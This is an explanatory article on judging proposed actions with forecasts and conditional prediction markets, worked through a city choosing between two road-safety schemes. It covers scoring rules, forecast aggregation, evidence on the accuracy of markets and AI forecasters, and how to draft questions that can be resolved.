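# Using forecasts and prediction markets to evaluate proposed actions

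## What it means to judge an action by forecasts

Judging an action by forecasts means scoring it by what forecasters expect to happen if it is taken. Someone picks an outcome that matters and asks a group of people how likely it is under the proposed action and under each alternative. The forecasters may state probabilities, or they may trade in a prediction market, where they buy and sell contracts whose payout depends on an event. Either way, the decision-maker has a forecast for each option before choosing, and can check some of the forecasts afterwards. The economist Robin Hanson proposed the market version in 1996.

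Suppose a city can fund one of two road-safety schemes, A and B, and the council wants fewer serious injuries. It asks for a forecast on each scheme: if the city adopts it, how likely are serious injuries to fall by at least 10% within 12 months? If the forecasts are 60% for A and 45% for B, A looks better on this one goal. The forecasts don't cover what the schemes cost or who has to live with the roadworks, so the council still has to weigh those things itself.

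The 60% could come from a community forecast, which is one number computed from many people's forecasts. If five forecasters give A 40%, 55%, 60%, 70% and 75%, the median is 60%. A community forecast takes little effort to collect, and the council has it before spending anything.

The forecast could also be a market price. Forecasters in a survey can revise their answers too, but a trader who hears news early makes money by acting on it at once, so prices tend to move quickly. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) describes one such price through August 2003. The betting exchange Tradesports listed a contract on whether John Poindexter, a Pentagon research official, would be out of his job by the end of that month. Early trading put the price at 40, implying a 40% chance. Within minutes of the first reports that he was about to resign, the price rose to around 80. It fell back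 towards 50 as the weeks passed without a resignation date, then closed at 96 on the day he announced one.

Forecasts can be checked afterwards against the resolution record, the stored history of questions, the forecasts people made on them and how the organiser officially settled, or resolved, each one. After a year the city counts its injuries and the question about A resolves yes or no. A single resolution is weak evidence. If A had a 60% chance and injuries did not fall, the forecast may still have been sound, since that should happen four times in ten. But if the same forecasters have given "60%" on fifty earlier questions, about thirty of those should have resolved yes. Forecasters call this agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies calibration. Because the city never built B, nobody will ever settle the question about B, so the record can test the forecast for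 A but cannot directly test the comparison that led the council to pick A.

### Contracts, prices and refunds

The simplest contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose it trades at 60 cents. A trader who thinks the event is 70% likely expects the contract to pay 70 cents on average, so she buys. A trader who thinks it is 50% likely expects only 50 cents, so he sells. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until the two balance, which is why people read a price of 60 cents as a probability of about 60%.

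That reading assumes, among other things, that traders are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about the average payoff and not about the spread around it. Wolfers and Zitzewitz think this is reasonable for the small sums people usually stake, except when the event is tied to the traders' own fortunes. For example, a contract that pays out in a depression may sell for more than the probability of a depression, because a dollar is worth more to its holder then.

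The economist Charles Manski's *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* raises a deeper objection. It argues that even when traders are risk-neutral, the price only partly determines their average belief and doesn't show how far they disagree. For example, if every trader stakes $60 and the price is 60 cents, a buyer gets 100 contracts, while a seller, who risks 40 cents per contract, can sell 150. The two sides match only if there are three buyers for every two sellers. The price therefore shows only that 60% of traders put the event's probability above 0.6 and 40% put it below. The buyers' beliefs could lie anywhere between 0.6 and 1, and the sellers' anywhere between 0 and 0.6, so the average belief could be anywhere between 0.36 and 0.84.

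That range is very wide, but its extremes require unusual groups of traders. Wolfers and Zitzewitz, in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied with conditions under which the price equals the average belief exactly, and found that the two are usually close in a broad class of models. For the council, a gap between 60 and 45 is probably large enough to trust despite the possible difference between price and average belief, but a gap between 52 and 50 probably isn't.

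If the council cares how far injuries fall, and not just whether they pass the 10% mark, it could use either of two other contracts. An "index" contract pays in proportion to a quantity, say one cent for each percentage point by which injuries fall, and its price approximates the average fall that traders expect. A "spread" contract has a fixed stake and payout (pay $1, receive $2 if injuries fall by more than some cutoff), and traders bid on the cutoff. With an even-money bet like this one, the cutoff settles near the median fall that traders expect.

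None of these contracts covers the choice between A and B. For that, the city needs conditional contracts. Hanson's *Policy Markets* describes bets of this kind, which the organiser calls off if a stated condition fails. Suppose a trader pays 60 cents for a contract on scheme A. If the city adopts A, she gets $1 if injuries fall by 10% and nothing if they don't. If the city adopts B instead, the organiser cancels the trade and refunds her 60 cents. A second contract works the same way for B.

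The refund is what makes the price conditional. Write *c* for the chance that the city adopts A, *q* for the chance that injuries fall given that it does, and *p* for the price. The buyer's expected profit is

*c* × (*q* − *p*) + (1 − *c*) × 0.

This expected profit is zero when *p* = *q*, for any *c* above zero, so traders have no reason to price A lower merely because the council seems to prefer B. But the expected reward for being right shrinks as *c* falls. A trader who puts the probability at 70% and pays 60 cents expects to make 8 cents if the city has an 80% chance of choosing A, and only 2 cents if the chance is 20%. Traders will therefore put little work into forecasting an option that the council has almost ruled out.

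Hanson also gave a version that needs no refunds. It splits a dollar into four contracts, one for each combination of choice and outcome. Exactly one of the four will pay $1, so an organiser can sell the full set for $1 without any risk, and traders can then swap the pieces among themselves. For the city the prices might look like this:

| | Injuries fall by 10% | They do not | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
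| City adopts A | 48 cents | 32 cents | 80 cents |
| City adopts B | 9 cents | 11 cents | 20 cents |

The conditional probability for A is 48 divided by 80, or 60%. For B it is 9 divided by 20, or 45%. Comparing the prices without dividing, 48 cents against 9, would make A look five times as good, but most of that difference only reflects the traders' belief that the city will choose A. The Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange run by the University of Iowa, listed contracts of this kind for the 2004 US presidential election. They paid according to a party's share of the vote, but paid nothing if the Democrats nominated someone other than the candidate named in the contract. A low price could mean that the candidate was weak or just unlikely to be nominated.

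Even after the division, 60% is the chance of success in cases where the city adopts A, which may differ from A's effect on that chance. Hanson's slides, *Conditional Markets*, list "decision selection bias" first among potential problems, and it needs its own section.

### Scoring a forecast once the result is in

Traders settle up in cash. People who state probabilities need a formula instead, and choosing one was once a sore subject. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote from the US Weather Bureau that meteorologists had been arguing over how to verify forecasts for more than half a century, partly because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. The score that now carries his name is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If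 the city adopts A and injuries do fall, a forecast of 60% scores (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. If they don't fall it scores 0.36. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time, which makes a handy benchmark. (Some authors add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles every figure, so it is worth checking which version a published score uses.)

Why square the difference? Suppose a forecaster privately believes that scheme A has a 70% chance, and wonders whether to report something else. Her expected score, by her own lights, is 0.7 times the score if injuries fall plus 0.3 times the score if they don't:

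| Report | If injuries fall | If they do not | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

An honest report gives her the best expected score among all possible reports, not only these four. If she believes *q* and reports *r*, her expected score simplifies to *q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)², where lower is better. The first term reflects her uncertainty about the outcome, and her report can't change it. The second term penalizes misreporting and is zero only when *r* equals *q*. A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The more obvious choice, the unsquared difference, lacks this property. If she believed 70%, reporting it honestly would give her an average score of 0.42, while reporting 100% would give her 0.30, so she could improve her score by exaggerating.

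The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, with the sign flipped so that lower is again better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it does not. The two scores treat confident mistakes differently. A wrong forecast of 99% gets a Brier score of 0.98, not much worse than the 0.81 for a wrong forecast of 90%, but its logarithmic score is 4.6, double the 2.3 for 90%. A wrong forecast of 100% gets an infinite logarithmic score. An organiser who worries about rare disasters may want such severe penalties, but one careless entry can then ruin an otherwise good record, and many organisers would have to cap the forecasts they accept.

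This arithmetic assumes that the forecaster's report doesn't affect whether anyone settles the question. That assumption holds for weather, but it is less obviously true when a council reads the forecasts to decide what to build.

### Advice, rule or reward

How much any of these imperfections matter depends on what the organisation does with the number.

The mildest way to use forecasts is as advice. The council sees 60% and 45%, asks the engineers whether they agree, and may well choose B because it costs half as much. If a forecast looks odd, someone can ask why, and a bad one does limited harm.

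A city could instead commit in advance to adopt whichever scheme has the higher conditional price on a given date. This decision rule removes the council's discretion. Losing some of that discretion is useful, because officials can use it to ignore advice they dislike. But a pricing error can then lead the city to build the worse road scheme, and anyone who can move the price can choose the scheme. Hanson has suggested a compromise in which markets can veto a bill that they clearly price as harmful, while legislators decide whether to pass the rest.

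Forecasts can also be used to reward whoever makes the proposals. The city might pay its traffic consultants a larger bonus if fewer injuries are forecast under their scheme, or if fewer are recorded a year later. Forecasts then affect which schemes consultants propose, as well as which one the city chooses. Consultants will learn what raises their bonus, whether or not it also makes the roads safer. Developers can likewise use forecasts or outcomes as a training reward for an AI system that drafts proposals.

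A forecast good enough for the first of these uses may be far too weak for the other two.

### Where the idea came from

People have long bet on public events and noticed that betting odds contain information. Hanson added the idea of tying the bets to a decision. *My Best Idea* (2026), written thirty years to the day after he first posted the proposal, describes it as a simple combination of two familiar ideas: speculative markets are good at pulling together scattered information, and information is valuable mainly when it bears on a particular choice. In the late 1980s he had wanted markets on the topics that fill newspapers. Studying decision theory as a graduate student at Caltech persuaded him that the value lay in markets that estimate the consequences of each option.

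The 1996 page used the coming US election as its example. It compared the price of bets on war that are called off unless Clinton wins with the price of bets on war that are called off if he wins. The difference estimates whether his re-election makes war more or less likely. Hanson complained that traders in the Iowa markets bet only on who would be elected, not on what would happen afterward. He claimed that markets have several advantages over pundits: they update continuously, cost little, admit people without degrees or a television manner, and let anyone who thinks the price is wrong profit by correcting it. His argument depends mainly on the last advantage, which assumes that enough people trade. He acknowledges this problem in his later slides, which list thin markets among the potential problems.

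Robin Hanson published the idea in 1999 as "Decision Markets", in the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. In a talk of the same name that October, he used the example of forecasting what the level of crime would be under gun control.

A year later, Hanson's *Futarchy* proposed a binding version, a form of government in which citizens vote on values and bet on beliefs. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, calculated afterward, and a proposal would become law when betting market prices clearly implied that it would raise that measure. Hanson started from the claim that countries often adopt policies that well-informed people knew beforehand were bad. He argued that putting those people in charge would not help, because they might serve themselves and would soon stop being the best informed. A market has no fixed membership, since people who bet badly lose money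 and drop out. He thought GDP might already be an adequate welfare measure, and that legislators could improve on it by adding things like health, leisure and the environment.

The economist Tyler Cowen objected that values and beliefs are not so easy to separate. The road example partly supports his objection. A council that decides to count only serious injuries has stated a value, but it has probably also relied on a belief about which injuries the schemes can prevent.

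The first attempt at something like this inside a government never opened. In 2001 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked for proposals on using markets to aid decisions. This led to the Policy Analysis Market, which Hanson helped to design. Traders were to bet on political and economic conditions in the Middle East. Wolfers and Zitzewitz give as examples the growth of Egypt's non-oil output and whether US forces would leave a certain country within two years. Traders could also have bet on combinations of events, which would have shown how they thought one event would affect another. On 28 July 2003 Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the project as a betting parlour on terrorism. They had found the assassination of Yasser Arafat among the possible contracts in faint sample screens on its website. The Pentagon cancelled the programme within a day. Poindexter, whose office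 had run it and whose departure traders on Tradesports had been betting on, was gone by the end of August.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz thought it was a mistake to fear that terrorists would profit from their own attacks, since the market was unlikely to list such contracts and its stakes were too small to pay for an assassination. No one had traded, so the episode left no evidence on whether conditional prices help a government choose. The subtitle of Hanson's *The Policy Analysis Market* (2007) calls it "a thwarted experiment". By Hanson's account in 2026, organisations willing to try decision markets were still hard to find, because their decisions are usually political, and trials had begun to appear only in the last few years.

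## Choosing the signal: crowd forecasts, market prices, track records or AI forecasters

Most proposals never get a public prediction market. Exchanges run markets on elections, football and interest rates, but nobody runs one on injuries at a city's junctions. So the council has to find out which sources can answer its question before it compares their accuracy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, complains that prediction markets and Metaculus, a website where people forecast for points, both cover only a small sample of questions of general interest. The alternative used to be hiring a team of superforecasters, the people with the best records in past forecasting tournaments, which costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

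An AI forecaster is usually one or more language models with search tools and a routine for turning the results into a probability. It can forecast any question on request. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of studies by Metaculus, found that the better prize-winners in an autumn 2025 tournament spent about $1.40 per question.

An organisation can also gather its own crowd. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, describes a forecasting poll on disease outbreaks that his company, Hypermind, ran for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Five hundred public-health professionals and a few dozen of Hypermind's best forecasters took part, and the total prize budget was a few thousand dollars.

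The easiest signal to get is the track record of similar actions. If 9 of the last 20 comparable road schemes cut serious injuries by 10%, the council can forecast a 45% chance that a new one will do the same. Such baselines can be hard to beat. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film takings. It argues that these percentages understate the markets' advantage, because in sports, switching from the model to the market reduced error half as much as knowing the teams' win-loss records did. The bigger drawback for the council is that a track record gives A and B the same forecast if they are the same kind of scheme.

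| Source | Cost and speed | Coverage of obscure questions |
|---|---|---|
| Existing market or public crowd forecast | Free, immediate | Poor |
| Own poll or play-money market | A few thousand dollars in prizes, plus recruiting | Good, if informed people will take part |
| Superforecaster panel | Thousands of dollars, weeks | Good |
| AI forecaster | A few dollars a question, on request | Good, but less tested |
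| Track record of similar actions | Staff time | Needs comparable cases |

### How accurate the sources have been

Elections allow a direct comparison of market prices with expert models. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) computes daily Brier scores for eight forecasters over the last month of the 2024 US presidential race, partly with data from the exchange Kalshi. Four markets without tight limits on stakes scored between 0.166 and 0.185. PredictIt, which capped each trader at $850 per contract, scored 0.219. Three models based on polls scored between 0.241 and 0.252.

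That is limited evidence, because the presidential race is one event. Trump won, so anyone who gave him 60% every day scored 0.16 and anyone who gave him 50% scored 0.25. A Harris win would have reversed the order. Kalshi also beat the models in all seven battleground states, but Trump won all seven, so they amount to far fewer than seven separate tests.

The exception in the data is more relevant to a road scheme. Kalshi opened contracts on 24 House districts six days before the election, and they drew less than $250,000 in total. For those districts, the FiveThirtyEight model scored 0.192 and Kalshi scored 0.241. A market on scheme A would probably attract even less money than a House race.

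High volume doesn't guarantee accuracy either. According to *Price as Focal Point* (2026), Clinton and Huang examined more than 2,500 markets from the same election cycle and found that 78% of those on Kalshi predicted the outcome correctly, compared with 67% on Polymarket, a much larger exchange that runs on a blockchain. PredictIt did better than both with far less trading. This seems to contradict Crane and Strumpf, but the measures differ. A count of correct predictions treats a 51% forecast the same as a 99% forecast, and an exchange that lists more toss-ups will get fewer right even if its prices are just as good.

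Expert panels can improve on a price. In July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered questions for ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Some of the questions came from markets and crowd platforms, and the panel could see each platform's current number. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, compares scores on the 57 of these questions that have resolved. The panel's median scored 0.083 and the platforms scored 0.100 (lower is better), even though the platforms' numbers were ten days fresher than the ones the panel had seen. This is good evidence that skilled people can correct a price, but weaker evidence of how they would do without one.

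Play-money markets seem to forecast about as well as real-money ones. Over more than 200 American football games, Servan-Schreiber's play-money market NewsFutures and the real-money exchange TradeSports competed with 1,947 individual forecasters. NewsFutures finished sixth and TradeSports eighth. He later compared play-money prices on Hypermind with prices on two real-money markets for four political upsets of 2016 and 2017, including Brexit. He found Hypermind's prices 16% more accurate than PredictIt's and 17% more accurate than Betfair's. Four events are too few to prove much, and he makes his living from such markets. The football season is better evidence, though it shows only that any gap was small.

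Crane and Strumpf instead credit financial incentives. Kalshi's traders were 86% male and half were under 30, which critics took as a sign of bias. People who traded only once seemed to bet according to their politics, putting 73% of their money on Harris. But traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets had no relation to how their neighbourhoods voted. The two accounts may be compatible. In a play-money market everyone starts with the same stake, so only people who are repeatedly right gain influence over the price. A council could probably do without cash bets as long as it rewards accuracy over many questions.

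### Why a price can differ from a probability

Even if every trader knew the true probability, the price could miss it. The simplest cause is thin trading. In a market with six participants, the price may be whatever the last of them paid on Tuesday. (Someone may also move it on purpose, a problem for a later section.)

Fees and tied-up capital distort prices most for unlikely events. Suppose an event has a 3% chance of happening within a year, and the exchange pays no interest on stakes. A trader who thinks "yes" is overpriced can bet on "no", which gives her a 97% chance of receiving a dollar at the end of the year. If she could earn 4% elsewhere, she will pay at most 0.97 / 1.04, or 93.3 cents, so she won't bet against "yes" until its price passes 6.7 cents. The price can stay at 6 cents, double the true chance, because no one has a reason to correct it. A fee of one cent per contract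 raises the limit to 7.7 cents. If the market settles in a month instead of a year, the limit without the fee falls to 3.3 cents.

The depression contract in the previous section carries a risk premium, which can be large. If a dollar is worth twice as much to traders in a depression, and the chance of one is 10%, a contract that pays $1 if it happens will sell for about 18 cents, since 0.1 × 2 / (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1) is about 0.18. A finance ministry asking about a budget can't ignore this premium, but the council can, because a road scheme hardly affects traders' wealth.

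Researchers have long found that bettors overpay for unlikely outcomes, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) tests for it in 588 million trades on Polymarket. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, while purchases at 90 cents or more gained 0.83 cents per dollar. At a 19.3% loss, events priced at 5% would happen about 4% of the time.

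The size and direction of the bias are both uncertain. The 95% confidence interval around the 19.3-cent loss includes zero. The loss fell to 6.3 cents when each contract had equal weight. When related contracts were grouped into events and the events had equal weight, unlikely outcomes made a profit of 4.1 cents. The usual pattern appeared in politics and cryptocurrency but not in sports, and *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) cites earlier work that found the reverse bias in baseball and ice hockey. Fees and tied-up capital probably don't fully explain the losses, which persisted in markets without reported fees and were no smaller where traders needed less cash to bet against an outcome.

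Applying the same correction to every price would be a mistake. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) points out that a single calibration curve for a whole exchange can hide differences between categories and between long and short horizons. Anyone who needs to distinguish a 2% risk from a 5% risk should look at how the same exchange priced similar questions a similar time before resolution. The bias hardly matters for a choice between 60% and 45%.

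### Turning many forecasts into one

The median is a sensible default for combining the probabilities an organiser collects, because one careless entry barely moves it. The five forecasts for scheme A in the previous section have a mean and median of 60%. If the forecaster who meant 40% types 4%, the mean drops to 53% but the median stays at 60%. Metaculus uses the median for yes-or-no questions, and its public community forecast also gives recent forecasts more weight.

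Giving recent forecasts more weight helps when news arrives while the question is open. If the engineers publish a critical review of scheme A in March, forecasts from January are out of date and should count for less. If no news has arrived, the older forecasts are as good as the new ones, and discounting them only reduces the effective size of the crowd.

Weighting by skill can make a large difference. Metaculus runs tournaments in which it takes the median of AI bots' forecasts and scores it against a team of ten professional forecasters. A score of zero means the two did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the ten best bots and −12.08 for all 274. In the spring tournament, the best bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and much larger teams did clearly worse. Combining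 a few good forecasters cancels some of their individual errors, but adding hundreds of weaker ones brings in errors that many of them share, which the median can't remove.

The last method pushes the average away from 50%. Suppose five forecasters start from even odds and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Their evidence together justifies odds of (7/3)⁵, about 69 to 1, or 98.6%. If all five had merely read the same engineer's report, the right answer would still be 70%. Both the mean and the median give 70% in either case. Real crowds are somewhere in between, so an organiser can stretch the average *p* into a new forecast *p*\* with a factor *a* greater than 1:

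ln(*p*\* / (1 − *p*\*)) = *a* × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

With *a* = 1.5, a forecast of 70% becomes 78% and a forecast of 50% doesn't change. This adjustment improves the forecast when people bring different information and forecast separately, but makes it worse when they share an office and briefing papers, as council staff do.

The organiser should estimate *a* from resolved questions. A common version, Platt scaling, also fits a constant that corrects a general lean towards yes or no. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. The fitted factor can be below 1, which means the forecasts were already too extreme. Human crowds may well need a different factor from bots.

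### Reading a resolution record

Choosing forecasters by skill, or fitting a factor, requires a record of resolved questions. Calibration is the obvious thing to check, and it isn't enough. Someone who says 50% about everything is perfectly calibrated if half the events happen, and no use to anybody. A standard formula, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, set out for testing AI forecasters, splits the Brier score into three parts. First sort the forecasts into groups, with all the forecasts near 80% in one group, for example. Then

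Brier score = *ō*(1 − *ō*) + (1/*N*) Σ *nₖ*(*pₖ* − *oₖ*)² − (1/*N*) Σ *nₖ*(*oₖ* − *ō*)².

Here *N* is the number of forecasts and *ō* is the share of all events that happened. Group *k* holds *nₖ* forecasts with an average of *pₖ*, and a share *oₖ* of its events happened. The first term is the uncertainty of the questions themselves, which no forecaster can change. The second is calibration error. The third is resolving power, the forecaster's ability to separate events that happen from events that don't, and it lowers the score. Take 100 questions, of which 50 resolve yes:

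| Forecaster | Forecasts | Events that happened | Calibration error | Resolving power | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% on all 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 80% on 50, 20% on 50 | 40 and 10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Cat | 90% on 50, 10% on 50 | 40 and 10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The council can correct for Cat's overconfidence by reading her 90% as 80%, but no such adjustment would make Ann's forecasts useful. Resolving power therefore matters more than calibration for comparing proposals. Servan-Schreiber reports that events Hypermind prices at 80% happen very close to 80% of the time, and those it prices at 25% close to 25%. This suggests that Hypermind is well calibrated, but it doesn't show how often its prices can depart from the base rate. Calibration is also hard to judge from a few forecasts. Of ten events forecast at 80%, anywhere from six to ten could happen without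 suggesting poor calibration.

Many comparisons between forecasters are misleading because their questions differ in difficulty. A Brier score of 0.10 is poor on questions whose answers are nearly certain and excellent on toss-ups. ForecastBench adjusts for this on its market questions by subtracting the market's own score on each one. Dominus shows that the published index can still drift. The superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points in four months because the pool of questions that sets the scale had become harder, although their forecasts and difficulty-adjusted score had not changed. About half the questions in that pool have market prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so forecasters have little room to distinguish themselves.

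The safest way to compare two forecasters is to use only questions that both answered. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares language models this way, using a sample of 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. It calculates the difference between two models' Brier scores on each shared question, then puts a confidence interval around the average difference.

Telling two similar forecasters apart can take hundreds of questions. Suppose the difference between their scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2. Over *n* independent questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.2/√*n*. If one forecaster is truly better by 0.02, that gap equals only one standard error with 100 questions, and the worse forecaster will come out ahead about one time in six. With 400 questions the true gap equals two standard errors, but the observed gap will be at least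 that large only about half the time, because luck is as likely to shrink it as to widen it. To see a gap of at least two standard errors four times out of five, the council would need about 800 questions.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that only about 350 questions are needed for the same gap and the same four-in-five chance, which implies a smaller standard deviation of around 0.14. The standard deviation shrinks when forecasters mostly agree. Dominus gives a 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.035 for the superforecasters' lead over the market on 57 questions. That implies a standard deviation of only about 0.065, probably because the superforecasters had seen the market price and often stayed close to it. The independence of the questions matters as much as their number. Twenty questions about road injuries in one city during one icy winter amount to far fewer than twenty separate tests.

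### AI forecasters in late 2026

The most careful live tests put AI systems level with very good human forecasters on ordinary questions. In Metaculus's tournaments, bots and professionals answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. The scores below are for a team of the best bots:

| Tournament | Bot team's score against professionals | 95% interval or p-value |
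|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 |

The spring comparison used 99 questions. The summer p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the professionals could still be moderately better or worse than the bots. According to Wilson, four of the ten professionals each beat every bot in the summer, compared with nine in the spring.

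*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) reports that the best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41). The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation. The institute planned a new round for autumn 2026.

A good score on market questions may largely reflect the market price available to the forecaster, which is a problem for an obscure question like the one about scheme A, where there is no price. Dominus found that 442 of the benchmark's 527 entries did significantly worse on market questions than the price available to them, and none beat it once he allowed for the number of tests. The institute also ran its own baseline models with and without the price. On an index where always answering 50% scores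 50, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9. Those baselines are, however, much weaker than Cassi's system, which has search tools and came closest to beating the price.

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 Kalshi questions at five points in each market's life, without showing them the prices. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score 17% lower than the market's just after opening, but 83% higher just before closing. Across all five points, it beat the market by 30% on questions priced near 50%. *TimeSeek* gives no confidence intervals, and newer models have replaced all ten. But it makes sense that AI forecasters add most where few people have traded yet, which is the council's situation.

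Contest results are harder to interpret. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026. De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, had written a year earlier that the best models couldn't compete with the best humans, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* now thinks they are close. However, a place in the Cup also depends on how many questions an entrant answers. In the spring 2026 Cup, one Metaculus bot ranked 33rd out of 1,130 people, and still 33rd when compared with only the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

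The council has to ask conditional questions, beginning "if the city adopts A", and none of these tests included any. When the Forecasting Research Institute tried such questions in about late 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. The experts it consulted a year later expected gradual improvement but still rated AI below top superforecasters on conditional questions. The institute was working on a better test.

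### Leaked answers in tests on past questions

Many claims about AI forecasters come from backtests, in which a system forecasts questions that have already resolved. Backtests are quick and inexpensive, but the system may have access to the answer. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. The outcome may be in the model's training data, or the model may find later information while researching the question, for instance on a web page that has been updated but still shows an old date. Instructing the model to ignore what it knows doesn't work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to answer as if they didn't know the outcome.

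A small leak of answers can make an AI forecaster appear to beat humans. The same synthesis describes a backtest in which a system called AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median (lower is better). If leaked answers let a system score zero on 3% of questions, a score that would have been 0.111 without leaks would become 0.108. Nobody has shown that this happened. The paper on AIA Forecaster reports leaks in 1.65% of search results and acknowledges the problem, and Metaculus considers its claim the most careful of those made. An earlier system scored 0.0934 against 0.0952 for a human crowd on 177 past questions, but its advantage did not reappear on a different set of questions.

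Developers can reduce the risk by using only questions that resolved after the model's training data ends and by restricting searches to earlier dates, as Lee and colleagues did. Date filters are imperfect, so it is safer to test on questions that haven't resolved yet. In Foresight Arena, each forecaster posts a cryptographic fingerprint of its forecasts before the deadline and reveals the forecasts afterwards, so nobody can change them in between. A council can run a simpler test by asking an AI forecaster about fifty local matters that will resolve within a few months and filing the dated answers with someone who has no stake in the result. Fifty questions would be enough to identify a very poor forecaster, but too few to show which of two good ones is better.

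## Turning a proposal into questions that can be forecast and settled

The question "If the city adopts scheme A, will serious injuries fall by at least 10% within 12 months?" is too vague to settle without an argument. "Adopts" could refer to the council's vote or the end of construction. The question also needs a start date for the 12 months and a baseline for the 10% fall. If forecasters fill these gaps differently, they are answering different questions, and the median of their forecasts isn't an answer to any of them.

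### The action and its alternatives

The condition in the question could be the council's vote or the finished scheme, and the choice changes the forecast. Suppose A is hard to build and has a 70% chance of being ready on time. If it is ready, injuries have a 75% chance of falling by 10%, and if it isn't, they have a 25% chance. A forecast conditional on the vote is then

0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 60%,

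while a forecast conditional on timely completion is 75%. If B is simple and certain to be ready, its forecast is 45% either way. The council controls only its vote, so it needs the 60%. A question about completed schemes would flatter the proposal most likely to go wrong during construction. A vote also has a date and published minutes, so everyone can tell whether it happened.

If the condition is the vote, the question needs no separate rule for late building, because forecasters allow for delays in their answers. It does need a rule for amendments, since the council might fund only nine of the 12 junctions in the published plan for A. The question might require a vote by 30 June to fund at least 10 of the 12, and cancel the forecasts on A otherwise. A strict definition cancels more forecasts and wastes the forecasters' work, but a loose one makes the 60% an average over several schemes,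 including some that the council never meant to build.

It is easy to forget to ask what would happen with neither scheme. If the city normally has about 100 serious injuries a year, the number will fall by 10% or more from one year to the next about a quarter of the time by chance alone. So if the forecast with neither scheme is 25%, A raises the probability by 35 percentage points and B raises it by 20. Without that forecast, the council might credit B with the whole 45%.

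The condition "if the city does not adopt A" is a poor substitute for these separate alternatives because it combines B with doing nothing. If forecasters think B and doing nothing are equally likely if the city rejects A, they will answer 35%, which is not their forecast for either one.

### The outcome, the date and the data source

A usable outcome might be the number of serious injuries on all the city's roads in calendar year 2029, as published in the police's annual table, compared with the yearly average for 2024 to 2026. Counting the whole city includes crashes by drivers who avoid the new junctions and crash elsewhere. The baseline is a three-year average because councils tend to propose schemes after a bad year, and injuries usually fall after a bad year anyway. Fixing the calendar year means A and B are judged over the same period. The question should also state what happens if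 the police change their definition of a serious injury or stop publishing the table.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a routine for writing such questions, which the team used to turn experts' loose remarks about AI risk into 75 forecasting questions. A writer drafted several versions of each question, and the team compared how well they kept the expert's meaning, how easily someone could settle them and how much forecasters had to keep in mind. The team also imagined false positives, where a question resolves yes although the event it is about didn't happen, and false negatives. For the council, a false positive would be a fall in recorded injuries because the police had stopped attending some crashes.

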